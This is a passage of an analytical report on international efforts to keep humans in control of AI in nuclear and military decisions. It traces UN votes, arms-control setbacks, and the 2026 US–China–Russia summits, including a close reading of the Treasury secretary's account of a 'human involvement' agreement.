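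A government could vote this way and still stand by the pledge, because the resolution goes well beyond it. American objections also seem to have been partly about who makes the rules. On the same day, the Assembly passed a companion resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5. The American delegation had warned that the companion text could lead to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* presents the American vote on nuclear command as consistent with that outlook. Britain and France did not vote against the companion resolution, so they evidently objected to something in the nuclear text itself.

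Some of the text's supporters also had doubts. When the Assembly's disarmament committee discussed it on 3 November, the Swiss delegate said that it neglected what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons and lacked a concrete plan for the follow-up work. Egypt's delegate complained that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win wider agreement, but that the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back". Japan abstained, citing the need to balance AI's risks against its opportunities.

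At the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate said that the obstacle to disarmament was that China and Russia had not engaged in meaningful arms control, "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

### Arms control without New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says efforts to extend it failed mainly because of Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries that an arsenal within the treaty's limits might be too small now that China was expanding its own.

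The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, even after the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Nine days earlier, Chatham House had mentioned reports of an emerging consensus at the conference. In July, China tested a missile over the Pacific, its third such test since the 1980s.

The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the US and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each. The RSIS commentary gives about 3,700 for the United States and 4,309 for Russia, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. By that narrower count, the United States has about six times as many warheads as China, compared with about seven times in 2023. China still argues that its arsenal is too small for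 it to join three-way talks on reductions.

Researchers at Perry World House see some hope despite this record. They doubt that anyone can adapt Cold War treaties to three large nuclear powers, but think that AI in nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than most other nuclear or AI questions. They point out that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years even though the technology changes fast. They add that much military AI has commercial origins, which makes some of the testing standards public and easier to cite in an agreement.

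The argument about speed is plausible for nuclear command, where governments replace equipment slowly and test it carefully. It is weaker for the ordinary planning and intelligence software that feeds into nuclear command, since the Pentagon has been giving its staff commercial models within months of their release. Public testing standards would also not solve Lin's verification problem.

### Beijing and Washington

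Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House suggested that they could reaffirm the 2024 pledge, and said that its greatest value might be in showing that major powers could agree on the subject at all. It also wanted them to discuss what each would do if an AI error caused an emergency. After the meeting, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Unlike the pledge, this measure protects both governments from third parties and requires neither to restrain its own armed forces.

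In his opening remarks at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Trump had earlier written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

Xi's phrase in Washington resembles the Lima sentence, in which he accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it refers to the development of AI as a whole. He used it at a time when American AI executives were publicly warning that the technology could escape control. A government could supervise AI research firmly and still give its generals software that misleads them.

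The day after the summit, the White House said the two governments had established a channel for dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange due in November. Axios reported that the announcement also included a channel for AI incidents, which is close to what Chatham House had asked for in May. The two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also declared AI valuable for competing with each other, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

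If a Chinese program wrongly reported an American attack, a call to Washington through an incident channel might expose the mistake, provided that officials had time to make the call and believed the answer. However, the White House did not describe the channel as a nuclear measure, and it is unclear from existing accounts who would use it or how quickly.

### Shenzhen

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, this time with Vladimir Putin. The day before, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), Isabelle Williams listed outcomes that would make the meeting productive. The first was a commitment by all three countries to "meaningful human control" over nuclear use, with senior officials assigned to discuss AI and nuclear risk. She also hoped for safety reviews of nuclear systems, better crisis communications between Washington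 and Beijing, and talks on advance notice of missile tests. She advised readers to keep their expectations modest.

The three leaders issued a declaration of four short points. In the last, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or human control. The leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control negotiations. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

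The promised dialogue still has some value, because Beijing had suspended its arms control consultations with Washington in July 2024 and Xi publicly agreed here to discuss nuclear risks with both of the larger powers. But the leaders did not take up Williams's first item, even though all three governments had already made separate statements in favour of human control and could easily have repeated them together.

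### Bessent's account

The news about AI came a day later, and only from the American side. Trump had said no more than that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

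| | Lima pledge, November 2024 | Bessent's account, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Whether to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" by AI, or only "major" actions |
| What humans must do | Keep control | Be "involved" |
| Form | A nearly identical sentence in each government's readout | Remarks in a television interview |
| Who reported it | The White House and the Chinese Foreign Ministry | The American treasury secretary |

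Bessent described the scope in more than one way. He referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover each target on a list, while the others might cover only the order to start a campaign. A nuclear launch would count as major under any interpretation, so his account includes the case Biden and Xi had addressed.

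What the presidents accepted may include the pledge on weaker terms, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer approves a target every 45 seconds. Bessent was speaking off the cuff and may not have chosen the word carefully, but nobody can check what the presidents accepted without an agreed text.

Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account repeated Xi's general formula that AI should stay "always under human control". This is consistent with what Bessent said but does not confirm a commitment about military decisions. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Bessent, who had an interest in presenting the trip as a success.

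American conduct elsewhere gives some reason for caution. On 21 November CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened an agreement at UN talks on autonomous weapons. The agreement left open whether any future rules would be legally binding. The Trump administration may be willing to accept human involvement as a principle between two presidents while resisting any rule that others could hold it to. Its General Assembly votes in 2025 are consistent with this.

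### Survival or repetition

On a favourable reading, the principle has survived and spread. Trump kept it, though he rejected much of what Biden's officials had done on AI, and Russia and India have put versions of it on record. If Bessent's account is accurate, Xi and Trump have also extended it from nuclear weapons to military decisions generally. Perry World House credits international concern about AI with "modest progress" on nuclear risk outside traditional arms control, which was failing at the time.

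Kimball is more critical of the same record. In September 2026 he called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "insufficient", because governments had not agreed on definitions, rules of conduct or ways to hold one another to account. He wrote that the nuclear powers had not held sustained discussions on how each planned to apply the principle. After Shenzhen he welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

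The evidence supports one part of the first reading, that the principle survived. It does not show that the principle broadened between the United States and China, since that claim depends on a single interview. Kimball has the better case on practical results. Two years after Lima, neither government had told the other which nuclear command tasks it reserves for people or offered a way to find out.

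Repeating a principle can still be useful, because a government that later wanted to abandon it would have to contradict itself in public. But repetition guarantees little. The Shenzhen declaration also repeats the statement, first agreed by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won, yet every treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals has now ended.

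Officials could discuss human control in detail through the dialogue promised in Shenzhen and the AI channel set up in September, if their governments put it on the agenda. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unresolved issue.
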